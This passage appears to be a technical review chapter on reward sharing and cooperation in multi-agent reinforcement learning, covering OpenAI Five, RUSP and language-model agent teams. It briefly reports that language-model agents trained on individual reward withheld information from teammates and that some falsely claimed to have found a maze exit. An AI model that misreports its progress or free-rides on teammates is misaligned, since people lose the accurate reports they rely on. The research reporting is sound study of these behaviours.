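Researchers can also estimate a threshold by training agents in games too complex to solve by hand. In 2025, Willis and colleagues did this to find the self-interest levels of three games. They first trained agents with individual reward, adding one player at a time, and then increased sharing in stages of 18 million steps. The self-interest level was the largest share of its own reward that each agent could keep without the group doing significantly worse than at the best setting. The test was demanding because the agents started out selfish and had to abandon habits that had previously been rewarded.

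Two of the games, Commons Harvest and a version of Cleanup, had seven players. In Commons Harvest, players pick apples that grow back faster when more are left in the same patch. If they take the last one, none grow back. The table shows the group's total reward near the threshold in each game, averaged over five runs.

| Relative regard | τ for seven agents | Commons Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
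| 0.20 | 0.64 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 0.78 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.40 | 0.82 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.60 | 0.91 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | – | 4,313 |

In Commons Harvest, total reward almost doubled as τ rose from 0.78 to 0.82. The standard deviation between runs fell from 171 to 45, which suggests that at 0.78 some groups had already recovered while others were still depleting the patches. If so, individual groups changed more abruptly than the averages. Cleanup improved more gradually, which makes sense because a river can be partly clean, whereas a patch of apples either survives or disappears.

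Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level from five runs per game, at 0.29 to 0.33 in Commons Harvest and 0.25 to 0.29 in Cleanup. Agents in both games therefore had to give away at least about 70% of their rewards. Agents kept their earlier training in the later stages, so part of the improvement may have come from extra practice instead of extra sharing.

A follow-up experiment helps separate the two. Willis and colleagues took agents that had only played alone and trained them together at a fixed level of sharing. The agents did not learn to cooperate without sharing, but they did learn, though more slowly, with slightly less sharing than the estimated threshold. So it may take less sharing to teach new agents to cooperate than to convert selfish ones, as in the Stag Hunt. This gives some support to the earlier concern that OpenAI's heroes might have had selfish habits to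 unlearn.

In the follow-up, training at the estimated threshold gave the best results, ahead of full sharing in both games. Willis and colleagues suggest that credit assignment is easier for agents that keep more of their own reward. The follow-up supports the earlier credo result using different software, a second game and no parameter sharing, so each agent could develop its own policy. But in the table, the settings with more sharing than the threshold were not significantly worse.

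The third game shows that agents can cooperate poorly even when their interests don't conflict. Five players collect mushrooms, some of which reward only the player who eats them, while others reward everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the group's total. Willis and colleagues found that the mushrooms that rewarded everyone were the better choice even for a selfish player, because others would later eat the additional ones and the player would benefit again. Agents trained directly with five players never discovered this because the benefit came too long after the action, but agents that started alone and gradually gained companions did. The agents needed a better way to learn about delayed rewards, which more sharing would not have given them.

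### Letting agents learn the weights

The right amount of sharing depends on the game, so several researchers have developed methods that adjust it during training. In 2021, Peng and colleagues introduced Coordinated Policy Optimization (CoPO) for simulated traffic. Each vehicle learns from a mixture of its own reward and the average reward of nearby vehicles, and CoPO adjusts the mixture to improve results for all the traffic. Another method, D3C by Gemp and colleagues, learns a separate weight for every pair of agents. Willis and colleagues object that D3C is also designed to keep transfers of reward small, so it may stop short of the best outcome for the group.

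Radke and Tilbury (2023), in *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, let each agent adjust its own credo. One part of the agent learns how to act. A second part changes the credo's weights by 0.2 every 96,000 steps and learns which changes are followed by higher reward. In Cleanup, six agents that began with full sharing finished with an average reward of 320, compared with 264 for agents that kept sharing fully. In one run, a river cleaner switched to collecting apples halfway through, which produced the better division of four collectors and two cleaners.

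This is a preliminary result from four runs. The agents started from a setting already known to be poor and chose a random change 20% of the time, so some of the improvement might have come from random drift away from that setting. A comparison with agents that changed their weights entirely at random would have tested this. Radke and Tilbury also did not start any agents with purely individual reward. That would be a harder test, because each agent adjusts its weights to increase its own reward and may have no reason to start sharing.

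## Training under randomly drawn social preferences

Developers can also draw the amount of reward sharing at random for each training game, instead of fixing it or raising it on a schedule. The same agents then learn to play with a lot of sharing and with none, so developers can compare their behaviour in the two cases. OpenAI tried this briefly with OpenAI Five and gave it up. In 2020, one of its researchers published a more elaborate version for simpler games, and his agents kept cooperating after he removed all sharing.

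### Four values of team spirit

When OpenAI Five's developers first worked with team spirit (τ), they picked its value for each training game at random from a list of four. They hoped to encourage different styles of play, some very selfless and some very selfish. The network received the choice through an embedding, a table with a learned list of 128 numbers for each of the four values. After a short period, the developers decided the random selection wasn't helping and went back to a single value for all games.

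Because their tools could not remove an input, they left the table in place and always gave the network the same list. If g stands for the real observations, E for the leftover list, W₁ and W₂ for learned weights and B for a learned constant, the layer that receives the list computes

W₁g + W₂E + B

E is the same in every game, so W₂E + B is also a constant. The heroes could therefore learn nothing from the leftover list about the game they were in.

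A developer got the 55% win rate mentioned earlier by setting all 128 numbers to zero, a gain of little more than 1 point on the TrueSkill scale. The gain was probably not luck, because random changes to the same numbers in other directions always made the heroes play worse. The developers could not explain what was special about zero.

Using a list of zeros changed a constant inside a trained network but not the reward. The list was not one of the four options and does not represent a team spirit of zero, so the 55% is not evidence about whether sharing reward helps.

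The abandoned trial is also weak evidence against randomizing team spirit, because it was short and heroes that have to learn four styles presumably need more practice than heroes that learn one. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar problem with training a single policy on reward weights that changed from game to game. Although the policy could see the weights, training was unstable and the policy behaved almost the same under all of them. Training a separate policy for each set of weights produced much more varied behavior.

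If the heroes had learned to respond to the four lists, the developers could have had one network play games at low and high τ and counted the rescues at each setting. The comparison would have been better evidence of what sharing does than OpenAI's long training runs, where the heroes' skill rose along with τ.

### How RUSP assigns weights

*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) describes a method that also redraws the reward sharing in every game, but hides part of the result from the agents. Baker calls the method RUSP, after the last four words of the title. Baker, who worked at OpenAI, credits the idea to conversations with David Farhi, a co-author of the company's Dota 2 paper.

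Studies of social preferences more often keep the weights fixed. For example, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) adds a preference for fairness to a weighted sum of an agent's own reward and other agents' rewards.

RUSP begins each training game by dividing the agents into groups, choosing each possible combination of group sizes with equal probability. Three agents, for example, can form a group of three, a pair and a single agent, or three single agents. Agents share reward only within their group. Two agents can only form a pair or stay single, so they share nothing in half of their training games.

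Next, RUSP draws a random number between 0 and 1 for the weight that each agent puts on its own reward, and another for its weight on each other member of its group. It then divides each agent's numbers by their sum, so that its weights add up to 1. Suppose agents 1 and 2 form a pair and agent 3 is alone. For agent 1, the method draws 0.8 for its own reward and 0.4 for agent 2's. For agent 2, it draws 0.3 for both. The weights are then:

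| | Agent 1's individual reward | Agent 2's individual reward | Agent 3's individual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the three agents earn 3, 0 and 1 points, their final rewards are 2, 1.5 and 1.

Each agent receives only its own copy of this table, with random noise added to the entries, along with a measure of how noisy each entry is. RUSP draws these noise levels separately for each agent, between 0 and a maximum that Baker calls σ_max. One agent may therefore have an almost exact estimate of how much reward it shares with another, while the other agent has only a rough one. The value function receives the true weights and every agent's noisy copy, which makes its estimates steadier, but it is not used to choose actions.

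After training, Baker tests the agents in the original game. Each agent receives only its own reward, and an exact table tells it so.

### Team spirit as a matrix

The table of weights is a matrix, T. If ρ is the list of individual rewards, the final rewards are

r = Tρ

OpenAI Five's blend also has this form, with

T = (1 − τ)I + (τ/n)J

where I is the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and J is the matrix whose entries are all 1, so that J/n takes the team average. For five heroes at τ = 0.5, T has 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.1 everywhere else. At τ = 0 it is I, and at τ = 1 every entry is 0.2.

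Team spirit is thus a special case in which everyone belongs to one group and every agent gives all its teammates the same weight. Raising τ moves T along a straight line from I to J/n. RUSP draws matrices from a much larger space, including ones in which agents weight each other's rewards unequally. An agent can also weight a teammate's reward above its own, which no team spirit between 0 and 1 allows. When two agents form a pair, each has a 50% chance of doing this.

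RUSP can also change the total reward, which OpenAI's blend never does. In the example above, the agents earned a total of 4 points but received 4.5, because both members of the pair put a high weight on agent 1's reward. The total stays the same whatever the rewards are only if the columns of T add up to 1 as well as the rows. Both do under team spirit, but RUSP ensures this only for the rows.

### Reciprocity between two agents

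Baker first tested RUSP on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the example in the previous section, where a player can give up 2 points so that the other gains 4. During training, the game had a 10% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted ten rounds on average and the agents could not tell which round would be the last. They saw the round number and what both had done in the previous round.

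Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish agent if its partner responds to what it does. Suppose the partner cooperates until the agent first defects, and from then on the partner always defects. Cooperating throughout earns the agent 20 points on average, while defecting from the start earns it 4. Against a partner that always defects, cooperating loses the agent 2 points a round.

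Two selfish learners rarely come to reward each other's cooperation. They begin by choosing at random, so neither responds to the other and defecting gains 2 points in every round. Both tend to learn to defect before either learns to respond, which leaves no cooperation to reward.

RUSP gives a learner more varied partners. With these payoffs, cooperating in a single round raises an agent's blended reward if its relative regard is above 1/2. The random weights give an agent that much regard in three-quarters of the games with sharing, or three-eighths of all games. A learner therefore meets some partners that have an immediate reason to cooperate and others that don't. The noise makes it hard to know in advance which kind it faces, so it is useful to watch what the partner does. Baker compares this to training against a mixture of players that always defect and players that copy their partner's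 last move (tit-for-tat). The best policy against such a mixture is to follow the partner's lead.

He trained each version ten times and tested it in games of exactly ten rounds with no reward sharing. Agents trained only on individual reward always defected, while those trained with RUSP learned to cooperate with copies of themselves, and did so sooner when σ_max was higher. The RUSP agents also defected more against a fixed opponent that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so they had not just learned to cooperate with everyone. Noise during training made this reciprocity more stable.

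In another experiment, Baker varied how equally the members of a group shared. He drew the weights from distributions increasingly concentrated near 1, until the average draw was about 0.99 and groups shared almost equally, like OpenAI Five's heroes at τ = 1. Reciprocity emerged faster when sharing was less equal and when there was more noise. With nearly equal sharing and no noise, it never emerged. The two agents then know whether they share everything or nothing, so they can cooperate if they share and defect if they don't, without paying attention to each other's behaviour.

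The experiment's threshold for reciprocity was low. A policy qualified if, over ten rounds, it defected at least one more time against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator, whereas tit-for-tat would defect nine more times.

### Why the agents need different information

Noise alone was not enough. Baker compared three ways of adding it:

| Uncertainty levels | Noisy weights | Result |
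|---|---|---|
| Separate for each agent | Separate for each agent | Cooperation, with retaliation against defectors |
| The same for both | Separate for each agent | Cooperation, but often with constant defectors too |
| The same for both | The same for both | Constant defection |

A calculation suggests why the last version failed. An agent that learns nothing from its noisy weights can only rely on the average weights over all games. In half the games it shares no reward, and in the other half it weights the two rewards equally on average, so its average weights are 0.75 on its own reward and 0.25 on its partner's. Cooperating in a single round then changes its weighted reward by −2 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.25 = −0.5. If both agents have the same poor information, both have an immediate reason to defect, and each knows that the other does too.

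When two agents have different information, one may have good reason to think they share reward and start cooperating, while the other must infer from its partner's behaviour what kind of game they are in. Baker cites a related result from economics, a 1982 paper by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson on Prisoner's Dilemmas of known length, where constant defection is normally the only equilibrium. They showed that rational players will often cooperate if they are unsure of each other's strategy or payoffs.

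This can't be the whole explanation, because agents could also learn to reciprocate without noise, provided they did not share equally. He suggested that unequal weights help by creating a gradual transition from games where cooperating clearly benefits an agent to games where the benefit is doubtful.

In most of the experiments, each agent also had a 10% chance of being replaced by an earlier version of itself during training, and reciprocity was much less stable without this. Earlier versions probably help for the same reason as random weights, by exposing the current policy to behaviour that its latest copies no longer show.

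### Reputation among three agents

People also cooperate with those they have seen treat others well, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. To look for this, Baker had three agents play games that lasted 20 rounds on average. In each round, two agents chosen at random played the Prisoner's Dilemma while the third watched. Each agent carried a random label that changed from game to game, so the others could tell it apart during a game but could not know its character beforehand.

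In one test, the trained agent sat out until the last round, when it first met a fixed defector or a fixed cooperator. Agents trained with RUSP usually treated these strangers as the strangers had treated others. Agents trained on individual reward, or with random weights but no noise, never learned to do this.

In a second, harder test, a trained agent first played a few rounds with another trained agent, then watched that agent play a constant defector, and finally played both of them. Ideally it would cooperate with its old partner and defect against the defector. In some runs it cooperated with its partner up to 60% more than with the defector, but Baker describes this as far from perfect. Only agents trained with noise and a high proportion of past opponents showed any sign of tracking reputations in this test.

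The second test also mixes two abilities. The agent may cooperate with its partner out of direct reciprocity, since the two had played before, but its treatment of the defector must depend on what it observed. A referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, raised a similar doubt in a published review of *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation* (2020).

Baker's agents had to discover reputation and track it in their networks' memory. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, builds reputation into the game. Agents judge the behaviour they see by a fixed rule and average their opinions with those of nearby agents, and each agent's reputation affects its own reward. This encouraged cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma for larger groups and in Harvest, an apple-picking game like Commons Harvest. But a reward that depends on reputation gives even a selfish agent a direct reason to behave well, so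 cooperation is less surprising here than it would be with the original payoffs.

### Finding partners and fighting over food

The second half of Baker's paper is about whether agents can form teams without being assigned to them. In Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. If an agent's choice is not returned, it loses 2 points and the agent it chose gains 1. Sitting out earns nothing.

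An agent may be tempted to leave its partner. If Alice leaves Bob for Eve while Bob still chooses Alice, Alice gets 2 points for the new partnership and 1 for Bob's choice, and Bob loses 2. But Alice may then find it harder to keep any partner.

Agents trained on individual reward formed no teams and earned nothing. Agents trained with RUSP paired off even though they no longer shared any reward, and most pairs lasted for nearly the whole game. Pairs were less stable when every agent was trained with some weight on every other agent's reward than when the agents were first divided into groups. Baker also found that more noise made the pairs more stable, though a referee thought this effect was unclear and asked for a statistical test.

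Oasis is a more complicated game, set in a physical simulation. Its three agents each lose 1 point of health per step and regain health by eating from a shared pellet, which supplies between 2.1 and 2.7 points per step, enough for two agents but not three. An agent earns 1 point of reward for every step it survives and loses 100 when it dies, after which it is out of play for 100 steps. Agents can attack each other, so two of them can do well by working together to keep the third away from the food.

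With individual reward, deaths were split about equally among the three agents. With RUSP and a σ_max of up to 1, one agent suffered as many as 90% of the deaths in a game, which suggests that the other two had formed an alliance. These alliances were imperfect, since the pair controlled the food more reliably and earned more when Baker fixed the teams at two against one. Training was also slow, at about 3.8 million games for every 1,000 rounds of updates.

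Referees found this the weakest part of the paper. One pointed out that every training method had ended with a similar average reward, and asked in what sense RUSP had solved the problem. In the NeurIPS meta-review, the person who oversaw the reviewing made the same complaint about the number of deaths. The published paper reports more reward and fewer deaths with RUSP than with individual reward. However, teamwork between two agents need not serve the whole group, as when an alliance starves a third agent.

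Baker also tested RUSP in Harvest and Cleanup, the river-cleaning game described earlier. Agents earned total rewards comparable to those of earlier methods, although he did not compare them directly. Noise made no difference in either game, so cooperation there may not have depended on the wary reciprocity seen in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Total reward does not show how the agents sustained cooperation. Wu recalls an earlier study of Harvest in which selfish agents eventually preserved the apples without restraint, by using a beam to knock each other out of play.

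Two referees considered the paper ground-breaking, but two others thought it was not ready, mainly because it lacked a theoretical basis and compared RUSP only with individual reward. The paper also used just one set of payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Baker said was the first he had tried. He wrote that RUSP was no "silver bullet" and that he had tested it only with small numbers of agents. For larger groups, he suggested raising the amount of sharing gradually, as OpenAI Five's developers had done.

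### Cooperation with nothing shared

Agents still cooperated in the final tests, where each agent's reward gave no weight to any other agent's. An observer who saw only two agents cooperating for ten rounds could not tell whether they shared all their reward or none of it. How often agents cooperate is therefore poor evidence of a shared objective, and a test for a collective goal has to measure something else.

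These agents may have learned reciprocity simply because it served their own interests. The payoffs support this, since an agent earns far more by cooperating with a partner that reciprocates than by defecting. The agents trained with RUSP also defected more against a partner that always defects, as self-interested agents should. When an agent cooperates with such a partner, it loses 2 points a round and the partner gains 4. If the two shared reward equally, each would still get 1 point, but an agent with no share in its partner's reward just loses 2.

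The best evidence for the reply comes from agents that never shared reward. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed opponent, which had one random probability of cooperating in the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced. Across ten runs, the learners learned to cooperate with each other.

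Weis and colleagues then removed the uncertainty and the variety, one at a time. Agents that knew from the start who their opponent was defected, and so did agents that trained only against another learner. These results closely match Baker's. In both studies, agents learned to cooperate when they met varied partners and had to find out what each was like. Varied social preferences seem to be only one way to create these conditions.

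Cooperation arose from agents learning to exploit each other. An agent trained against many fixed opponents learned to adapt to its partner within a game. A second agent, trained against the first, learned to exploit it by steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such exploiters trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both did. Neither ever had a shared reward, so their cooperation can't be left over from one.

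Self-interest may not fully explain how Baker's agents behaved, however. A NeurIPS referee asked why they kept cooperating once they were certain that they shared no reward. In a two-agent game, an agent that knows it shares no reward also knows the same is true of its partner, and might expect the partner to defect. Baker replied that during training the partner often would not know this and might cooperate in case they did share reward. Even an agent certain of its own selfishness therefore had reason to see what its partner did before defecting.

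That explains how agents could learn to cooperate in games where one of them is unsure, but in the final tests both agents were certain. In training, both agents' uncertainty was below a tenth of the maximum in at most 1% of games, and only half of those involved no sharing. Training may therefore have done little to shape the agents' behaviour in this case, and some of their cooperation could be a habit carried over from games with more uncertainty or more sharing. Baker later found that agents generally did better at the final test if he told them their information was unreliable, even though it was accurate.

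Their treatment of unconditional cooperators is ambiguous too. A selfish agent would earn most by defecting against such a partner in every round, while a reciprocal one would cooperate. But a selfish agent can also cooperate because it fears retaliation. If it defects once to test a partner that plays tit-for-tat, it loses about 1.6 points on average. If the partner never retaliates, the agent can keep defecting and gain about 18. The test is worthwhile if more than 8% of partners are unconditional cooperators and the rest play tit-for-tat. If the rest never forgive a defection, the threshold rises to about half. Without knowing what mixture of partners the agents met in training, one can't say whether they cooperated out of caution or for another reason.

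Agents trained with equal uncertainty levels often kept cooperating with constant defectors, even though they were losing 2 points a round. This is harder to explain by self-interest. They had most likely learned to cooperate without learning when to stop, which would be a failure of learning and not a sign that they shared a goal with the defector.

A known last round would help to separate strategic cooperation from other kinds, because nobody can retaliate after it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses this test and finds that Anthropic's most advanced models cooperated more than half the time in the final round, compared with 10% to 20% for people. The paper takes this as a sign that the models value cooperation for itself, although a habit learned from examples could produce the same result. Baker's experiments could not include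 this test because his agents never knew which round would be their last.

In the Stag Hunt, too, agents can keep cooperating after the reward that taught them to cooperate is removed. Tang and colleagues used a version in which two players that hunt the stag together get 4 points each, while a player that hunts it alone loses between 5 and 100. Agents trained with PPO rarely learned to hunt the stag, so they trained separate pairs on randomly altered payoffs and then tested them in the original game. They proved that if the payoffs are drawn in a particular way, there is at least a 92% chance that at least one of five pairs learns to hunt the stag.

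Two more recent designs never train the learner on shared reward, which makes its cooperation easier to interpret. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) trains a selfish agent against partners with different social preferences. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) leaves the rewards unchanged and has each agent model its opponent.

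The same ambiguity applies to OpenAI Five. Its heroes could remember what had happened in a game, so in principle they could have traded favours even at a low τ. A hero might leave a creep to a teammate because of the shared reward and long horizon discussed earlier, or because the teammate tends to return the favour. At τ = 1 the heroes always share reward equally, so they have no need to expect favours in return or learn whom to trust. Any reciprocity was more likely early in training, when each hero still kept most of its own reward. A test for reciprocity would have been to replace one hero with a teammate that never helped anyone and check whether the other four stopped helping it.

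## Language-model teams trained on individual or shared reward

OpenAI Five's heroes left no record of their reasoning, so observers had to judge their teamwork from play alone. Teams of language models write out their reasoning and messages, and researchers can search this text for signs of cooperation at each stage of training.

*s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model teams trained on purely individual reward with teams trained on fully shared reward, and showed that the two can develop very differently. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) kept the reward fully shared and tested checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. It showed that a team can change a lot while its reward formula stays the same. Neither study tried partly shared reward, so neither could find a threshold like the one in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

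### A reward for the team's best answer

Jha and colleagues trained teams of four agents, all copies of one small language model. The agents have no roles or leader, and they all work at the same time. Each agent works on its own copy of the task and cannot see its teammates' reasoning. It can message one teammate or all of them, and it decides when to read the messages it receives.

The team succeeds if at least one agent reaches the right answer. Every agent then receives

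R = S(1 − 0.25f)

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and f is the fraction of its token allowance that the team used. A team that succeeds with half its allowance gets 0.875, and one that uses all of it gets 0.75. A failed team gets 0 however little it wrote, so it gains nothing by giving up early.

This reward differs from OpenAI's at τ = 1, which is the team average. If one of four agents answers correctly, the average gives each agent a quarter of a point, while this reward gives each a full point minus the token penalty. Jha and colleagues rejected the average because part of an agent's reward would depend on its own answer, which they expected would make agents work alone and then debate until they agreed. Their experiment therefore compares a selfish reward with a shared one, but the two are not endpoints of a blend like OpenAI's.

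OpenAI Five estimated advantages with a value function. Jha and colleagues used a method that does without one. Eight separate teams attempt each problem, and a team's advantage is

A = (R − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

If three teams succeed using half their allowance and five fail, the mean reward is 0.33. Each successful team then has an advantage of about 1.3, and each failed team about −0.8. Training applies each team's advantage to every token its members generated, including their private reasoning and messages.

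As with any fully shared reward, an idle agent gets as much credit as the one that found the answer. The method relies on comparing many teams to correct this, since idle agents should turn up more often in the teams that fail. If all eight teams fail at a problem, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. At the start of training, about 3% of teams succeeded at the harder of the two tasks. If all problems were equally difficult, about four in five would have had no successful team.

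### Private numbers and a maze

In one task, each of four agents receives a private number from 1 to 99, and the team has to list the numbers in ascending order. No agent can do this without hearing from the other three. In the other task, each agent searches its own copy of a maze of 391 rooms. Every junction has three doors leading deeper, and the exit is in one of 27 rooms at the far ends. An agent could find the exit alone, but a full search takes up to 780 moves, usually more than its token allowance permits. Agents can save their teammates moves by telling them which branches to skip.

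Each model trained for 200 updates. The number task used a 0.6-billion-parameter model with no prior practice at it. The maze task used a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had first learned to imitate scripted explorers that announced the branch they were taking and reported the branches they had finished.

Jha and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time. With individual reward, agents could still message each other, but an agent earned reward only if its own list was correct or, in the maze, if it reached the exit itself. Other teams kept the shared reward, but some had no messages and others learned by imitating successful teams instead of from advantages. For the maze, they also trained agents alone and counted a success if any of four independent copies found the exit.

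| Condition | Success with numbers | Success in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging team before the 200 updates | 2% | 85% |
| Shared reward | 93% | 90% |
| Individual reward | 13% | 91% |
| Imitation of successful teams | 35% | – |
| Shared reward, no messages | – | 70% |
| Four agents trained alone | – | 80% |

These figures come from 32 new problems per task, each attempted six times. Jha and colleagues trained each condition only once, so a second run could give different results. The 80-point gap in the number task is very unlikely to be an accident of one run, but the 1-point gap in the maze is too small to mean anything.

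They explain the maze result by saying that teammates' reports help an agent find the exit and earn its own reward. This gives an agent a reason to read reports, but not to send them. The first agent to reach the exit ended the episode and was the only one to earn individual reward, so a useful report could help a teammate get there first. The agents probably kept sending reports because they had learned to from the scripted explorers. Teams that began with the demonstrations used the same two message templates throughout the 200 updates. The maze result therefore shows that individual reward did not undo an existing habit of sharing, but it is much weaker evidence that individual reward could have created one.

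### How individual reward led to silence

In the number task, an agent that sends its number gains no information and helps only its teammates, so it does best to wait for theirs. Jha and colleagues describe the result as a social dilemma, because all four agents would do better if everyone shared.

With individual reward, more and more agents read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many never sent anything. By the end, the least active agent was silent in 85% of teams and the second least active in 39%. In the second half of training, about three-quarters of failed teams included an agent that sent no messages.

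Jha and colleagues also found that, over the last 50 updates with individual reward, silent agents answered correctly 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the others. When an agent was silent, its team's success rate was about 6 percentage points lower. With a shared reward, the silent agent's reward would have depended only on the team's result.

Comparing silent agents with the others probably overstates what an agent gained by staying silent. When one agent withholds its number, its three teammates can complete the list only by guessing, while the silent agent may still receive everything it needs, so part of the gap comes from harm to the teammates.

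The direct penalty for sharing was tiny. A 20-token message uses about 0.05% of the team's allowance, which lowers the reward for success by about 0.0001. The way advantages were calculated also slightly discouraged sharing. In the individual condition, Jha and colleagues compared each agent with all 32 agents that attempted the same problem, including its three teammates, so a teammate's success raised the average and slightly lowered the agent's own advantage.

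This made the individual reward mildly competitive. If they had blended rewards by OpenAI's formula and kept the same comparison, the weight on a teammate's reward, before dividing by the standard deviation, would have been

τ/4 − 1/32

This is negative when τ is below 0.125, so training at τ = 0.1 would still have given an agent a slight reason to prefer that its teammates fail.

With incentives this weak, the chance timing of messages may have mattered as much as the reward. Early in training, agents typically wrote 700 to 880 words of reasoning before they did anything else. If a teammate's message arrived while an agent was reasoning, a notification interrupted the agent, which then checked its inbox and often never sent its own number. Near the end of training with individual reward, 54% of interrupted agents sent nothing, compared with 16% of the others.

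The silent agents' reasoning contains little sign of a plan to withhold information. They intended to send their number in 47% of their turns and mentioned reward or credit in only 1%. They seem to have repeatedly got distracted, and individual reward gave them no incentive to correct the lapse. But written reasoning is an incomplete record of what drives a model's behaviour, so this doesn't rule out a learned tendency to wait.

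Jha and colleagues used the same prompt for both kinds of reward. It stated that all the agents would earn the same reward if any of them answered correctly, and that there was no bonus for being right individually. This was false for the agents trained on individual reward. Because the prompt was the same, it cannot explain why one team shared and the other did not. Telling agents in every problem throughout training that they had a common objective was not enough to make them share.

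### When sharing and division of labour appeared

At the start of training on the number task, about half the teams included an agent that never sent its number. In most of the others, agents exchanged direct messages. With shared reward, the agents switched partway through training to broadcasts, which go to all teammates at once. At first they repeated their broadcasts, but by the end, each agent broadcast exactly once in about 80% of teams.

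| Measure | Start | Shared reward, late | Individual reward, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that read messages before first sending one | 20% | 0.4% | 48% |
| Messages sent on the sender's first turn | 50% | 95% | 28% |
| Inequality in how much each agent sends (0 means all send equally) | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

With shared reward, the fraction of messages that agents sent on their first turn fell to 33% around update 100 before climbing to 95%. Repeated broadcasts probably explain much of the dip, since an agent sends its repeats on later turns. Someone who saw only this measure for the first 100 updates might have concluded that the team was becoming less cooperative.

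Broadcasting helped teams long before it was common. In the first 100 updates, teams in which each agent broadcast once succeeded 30 percentage points more often than teams that relied on direct messages, when both worked on the same problem with the same version of the policy. In the last 100 updates, the difference was 7 points. Agents also learned to act sooner. Their typical first stretch of reasoning shrank to 65 words, so they sent their numbers before a notification could distract them.

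The agents' prompt contained an example in which an agent broadcasts its number and asks for the others, so they did not have to invent broadcasting. A phrase from the example appeared in 23% of the messages sent late in training with shared reward. The reward made this suggested behaviour reliable but did not strictly require it, because three direct messages to a single collector would have been enough for success. Broadcasting also takes one message per agent, and it gives all four a chance to submit the right list.

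In the maze, most of the division of labour existed before the 200 updates began, because the agents had already learned from the scripted explorers to claim a branch as their first action. About 16% to 17% of claims duplicated a teammate's, and this share hardly changed during training.

Shared reward achieved little for teams trained without the demonstrations. They went from sending 1.5 messages per 100 moves to 9.8, but ended up solving only 13.5% of mazes. In 99.9% of cases, an agent's first move was through the first door on its list. In many of the early messages, agents falsely claimed to have found the exit.

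Jha and colleagues report that the messaging teams succeeded about equally often whichever door led to the exit, while teams without messages did much worse when the exit was behind the third. They attribute the difference to agents claiming different branches. But agents trained alone also spread almost evenly over the three doors, through random variation in their choices. Repeated exploration is better evidence that messages helped, because agents that could communicate had nearly half as much overlap in the rooms they visited as agents that could not.

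### Avalon-M1's organisations

Zarov and colleagues trained a much larger model, with 120 billion parameters, to run what they call an organisation. One copy of the model acts as chief executive. It receives a task, plans the work and hires up to eight more copies as specialists, whose roles it writes. They share files and a message board, and can read each other's full reasoning. The 147 training environments included software projects, financial trading and scientific problems.

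The reward is the sum of what all the agents earn during a task. Zarov and colleagues compare this total with the totals from other attempts at the same task, usually in groups of 16, and assign the resulting advantage to every token from every agent. They do not estimate each agent's contribution. They also add a few penalties, including one for tool errors, which applies to the tokens of the turn with the error, and one for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allows.

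This assigns credit very coarsely, since a single task can run to millions of tokens. The developers of another system, Kimi K2.5, trained only its coordinating agent because they considered assigning credit across a whole team too ambiguous. Zarov and colleagues were encouraged by earlier game-playing teams that learned with PPO from team reward alone. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

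The organisations' behaviour changed as well:

| Measure | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Lead roles, such as lead engineer, among hires for software projects | 1% | 11% |
| Attempts that include a review of a teammate's work | 40% | 67% |
| Attempts in which a specialist's reasoning plans or offers help to a teammate | 10% | Nearly 60% |
| Opening plans that split a software project by component | 71% | 36% |
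| Opening plans with separate building, testing and review | 22% | 49% |

Lead roles stayed at about 1% for the first 80 steps and then rose steadily. The leads mostly built rather than managed, spending 6.5% of their tool calls on coordination, compared with 31% for other specialists. Those specialists read the lead's work 15 times as often as they read other colleagues' work. The chief executive also used the lead's work as a summary of the project, and looked at the remaining specialists far less than in teams without a lead.

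Agents also reasoned about each other more. They increasingly noted which teammate had done which work, and late offers of help were often more specific. In a sports-betting task, for example, one specialist checked the shared files, found that a model was missing, and offered to help the teammate building it.

Some of these increases occurred simply because attempts got longer. Zarov and colleagues raised the time limit for a task from two hours to just over five during training, and the average attempt grew from 1.3 to 2.5 hours. Longer attempts have more chances to include a review. If the chance of a review in each hour had stayed constant, the extra time alone would have raised the share of attempts with a review from 40% to about 63%, close to the 67% observed.

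The increase in text is more convincing because Zarov and colleagues measured it per hour, and tokens used to write and read reviews rose from 900 to 2,900 per hour. Extra time also cannot explain most of the rise in offers of help, since by the same calculation it would raise the figure from 10% to only about 18%. However, that measure counts plans and offers, not whether the help arrived or what the helper gave up to provide it.

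Avalon-M1's agents became more attentive to each other while their reward was fully shared, so a rise in sharing cannot have caused the change. OpenAI Five's heroes stopped stealing kills and began saving teammates as team spirit rose, but some of that improvement could likewise have come from practice.

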